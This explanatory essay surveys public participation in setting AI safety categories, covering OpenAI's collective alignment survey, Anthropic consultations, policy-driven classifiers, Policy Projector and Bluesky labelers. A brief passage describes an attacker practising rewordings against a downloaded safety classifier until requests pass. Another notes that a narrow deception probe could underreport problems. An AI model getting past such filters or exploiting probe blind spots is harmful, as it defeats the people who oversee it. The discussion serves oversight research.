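OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI used the survey to try to improve its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec. They could write their own criteria for a good response, but OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, so participants had no obvious way to raise concerns about other subjects.

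A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing responses two at a time, a random ranking would have scored 50%, so 80% is good but leaves plenty of disagreement. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are the categories where it matters most who writes the definition.

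The company used two methods to turn the rankings into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and kept the proposals that increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read participants' explanations and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

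OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI revised its guidelines on political content, but did not adopt requests for tailored political messages or erotica for adults. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also says that it is less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and app developers can't override.

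### Consultation in 2026

More recent exercises have involved more people but given them less to decide. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears about AI, but did not ask them to choose or define categories. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56%. Dependence is not one of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories, so a survey like this could reveal what such a list omits.

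Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these might inform Claude's constitution and the behaviours it tests for, but has reported no change to either. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour, as defined by Anthropic's staff, fell markedly in several internal tests, although the company doesn't yet know whether the reminder helped or just the pause.

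OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Tools that let other people write the categories

A company that deploys a model can skip consultation and write its own definitions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that takes a written policy as input, makes this fairly cheap. Anyone can download and modify it under a permissive licence, and the larger of its two versions fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

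A school that noticed pupils using a new insult could add it to the policy the same day, without collecting examples and retraining a classifier, which should reduce lag. This approach loses some accuracy, however. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks. The added control also goes to whoever runs the service, so the pupils have no more say than before.

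Policy Projector, a tool from researchers at Apple and two universities, helps people work out which categories they need. It displays a model's inputs and outputs as dots on a map, with similar texts close together. A user defines concepts in ordinary language and combines them into rules, such as "if a text contains obscenities and the user is a child, block it". A rule can block the output, add a warning, or add or suppress a concept.

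*AI Policy Projector* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of its tool with 12 AI safety staff at one company. They looked at 400 emails and text messages that a model had summarised. After reading the company's existing list of harms, four of the 12 could find nothing missing, but all 12 found gaps once they used the tool. The extra time may explain some of this, since everyone read the list first, but seeing real cases probably helped too. One participant realised that the list did not cover explicit material shared between consenting partners.

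In about half an hour, the 12 participants wrote 24 policies and 31 concepts of their own, 28 of them distinct. They did similar work at the same company, so the variety suggests that any small team will leave out things another team would include.

The tool can also suggest missing concepts. To test this, the researchers hid eight of the 18 categories in a labelled dataset and checked whether the tool would rediscover them. It found 40% in a single run and 72.5% over three runs, but repeatedly missed "Adult content" and "Conspiracy theories & misinformation". Automated suggestions are useful as a check, but they can miss large, familiar categories.

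The social network Bluesky leaves the choice of labels to individual users. Since 2024 it has let anyone run a labelling service, which defines its own labels and attaches them to posts or accounts. Each subscriber decides whether a label should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. Someone afraid of spiders can subscribe to a service that labels pictures of spiders without changing anyone else's feed. Bluesky's own moderators still set minimum rules for everyone who uses its app.

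### The case for local vocabularies

Writers on digital sovereignty think choosing from a foreign company's options is not enough. Mukherjee and Mathew argue in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning* (2026) that a few Western developers now decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in languages such as Kannada and Amharic. In their example, a model may correctly translate every word of a sentence containing a caste term and still miss the insult, because it relies on assumptions learned from mostly English-speaking designers.

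Mukherjee and Mathew propose "semantic ownership", in which native speakers and cultural experts would write the constitution for their language and the difficult cases used to test it. Companies would base policy teams in the regions they serve and hire language specialists to design categories, not just to label posts. Mukherjee and Mathew consider crowdsourced exercises a start but warn that they can feel tokenistic.

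Neither large public trial tested this proposal. Anthropic's participants were all American, and OpenAI's had to read English, though they could write their explanations in another language. The best evidence is indirect. Saakyan and colleagues found that culture affected some safety ratings, but less than individual differences did. This suggests that a community could usefully rewrite the entries where its judgements differ and share most of the rest.

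It also raises the question of who speaks for a community. A Kannada speaker from a dominant caste and one from an oppressed caste may disagree about whether a word is an insult, and a local committee could adopt the dominant-caste speaker's view as easily as a foreign company could. Mukherjee and Mathew acknowledge a related danger, that authoritarian governments could use the same methods to enforce conformity in the name of culture. They reply that a Western monopoly creates the resentment that authoritarians exploit. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a developer tell whether a list that prohibits "harming the national image" comes from a community or from its rulers.

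Some communities might prefer to own the whole model. *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap* (Guo, Schnitzler and Gero, 2026) describes four workshops in which over 100 creative writers imagined language models run by and for writers. All had volunteered because the idea interested them. They wanted continuing consent over the use of their work and tended to favour small models they could run themselves. They discussed data and ownership more than safety categories.

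### Do the objections hold up?

Critics of participation can argue that the public rarely sees information about threats, and OpenAI's survey gives them some support. Participants judged each case in isolation, where a political message tailored to one voter looks harmless. OpenAI's review also took into account that a campaign could do real damage by sending a different message to each of ten million voters. But this kind of threat is not secret, and the company could have explained it before asking for rankings.

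Secret information is a harder problem, because a company can't show 1,000 members of the public how someone might get past its weapons filter. In its trial, Anthropic found only a small difference in harmlessness between the public's principles and its own. This is mildly reassuring about everyday harms, but ordinary raters probably wouldn't recognise a dangerous answer about pathogens.

Publishing a list may also make it easier to get around. None of these trials compared a public list with a secret one, so they don't show how much easier. An attacker can download the gpt-oss-safeguard classifier, and one who also had a site's policy could practise rewording a request until it passed. Using different policies on different sites might reduce the risk, because a wording that gets past one policy may fail on another.

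The objection that having many lists prevents comparison is well supported. Two of Lam and colleagues' participants wrote a concept for bullying, which one defined as abusive content meant to make an individual feel bad and the other as "content that affects the user's mental health and state". A message about a death in the family would fit only the second definition, so their counts of bullying would not be comparable. Anthropic's trial avoided a milder version of this problem by making the public's list the same length as the company's, which meant dropping everything below the cut-off.

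Finally, people may switch a protection off, sometimes with good reason. One participant in the Policy Projector study wrote a rule against blocking violent threats in message summaries, because the person receiving a threat needs to know about it, and the stricter setting would have been more dangerous for that user.

Whether users should be able to turn off a category depends largely on whom it protects. A Bluesky user who turns off a label for gore mostly affects what that user sees, but someone who turns off a filter for weapons instructions puts other people at risk. So does a company that leaves weapons out of its policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The tool doesn't prevent this, because the developer always decides which policy to use.

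### Who chooses what a probe detects?

Nearly all of these trials let people choose principles for a model's answers or rules for its inputs and outputs. Participants did not decide what a probe should look for in a model's activations. They came closest with Policy Projector's "suppress" action. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool uses a handful of examples of a concept to learn an adjustment to the activations of Llama 3 8B, which changes what the model writes. A participant who wrote a concept and chose to suppress it was therefore deciding what to steer inside the model.

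This is only a partial exception. A separate model, with no access to Llama's activations, detected the concept from the text with 85.8% accuracy. Only four of the 24 policies used "suppress", and the researchers say this kind of steering is not ready for real products. All the participants were Apple employees. Karny et al. and Guide Labs also involved people from outside their teams, but not in choosing the concepts.

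The gap matters because the same word can mean different things in a public principle and an internal probe. The public might ask for an honest chatbot, while the company's "deception" probe detects only some kinds of deception. The company would then report few problems, and the people who asked for honesty would have no way of knowing which kinds the probe didn't cover.

The technical obstacles to involving members of the public seem small. The pipeline for persona vectors starts from a trait's name and a short description, which they could write. They could also sort borderline examples and choose a threshold after seeing how many false alarms each option would cause. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a white lie should count as deception, but they wouldn't need to understand activations.
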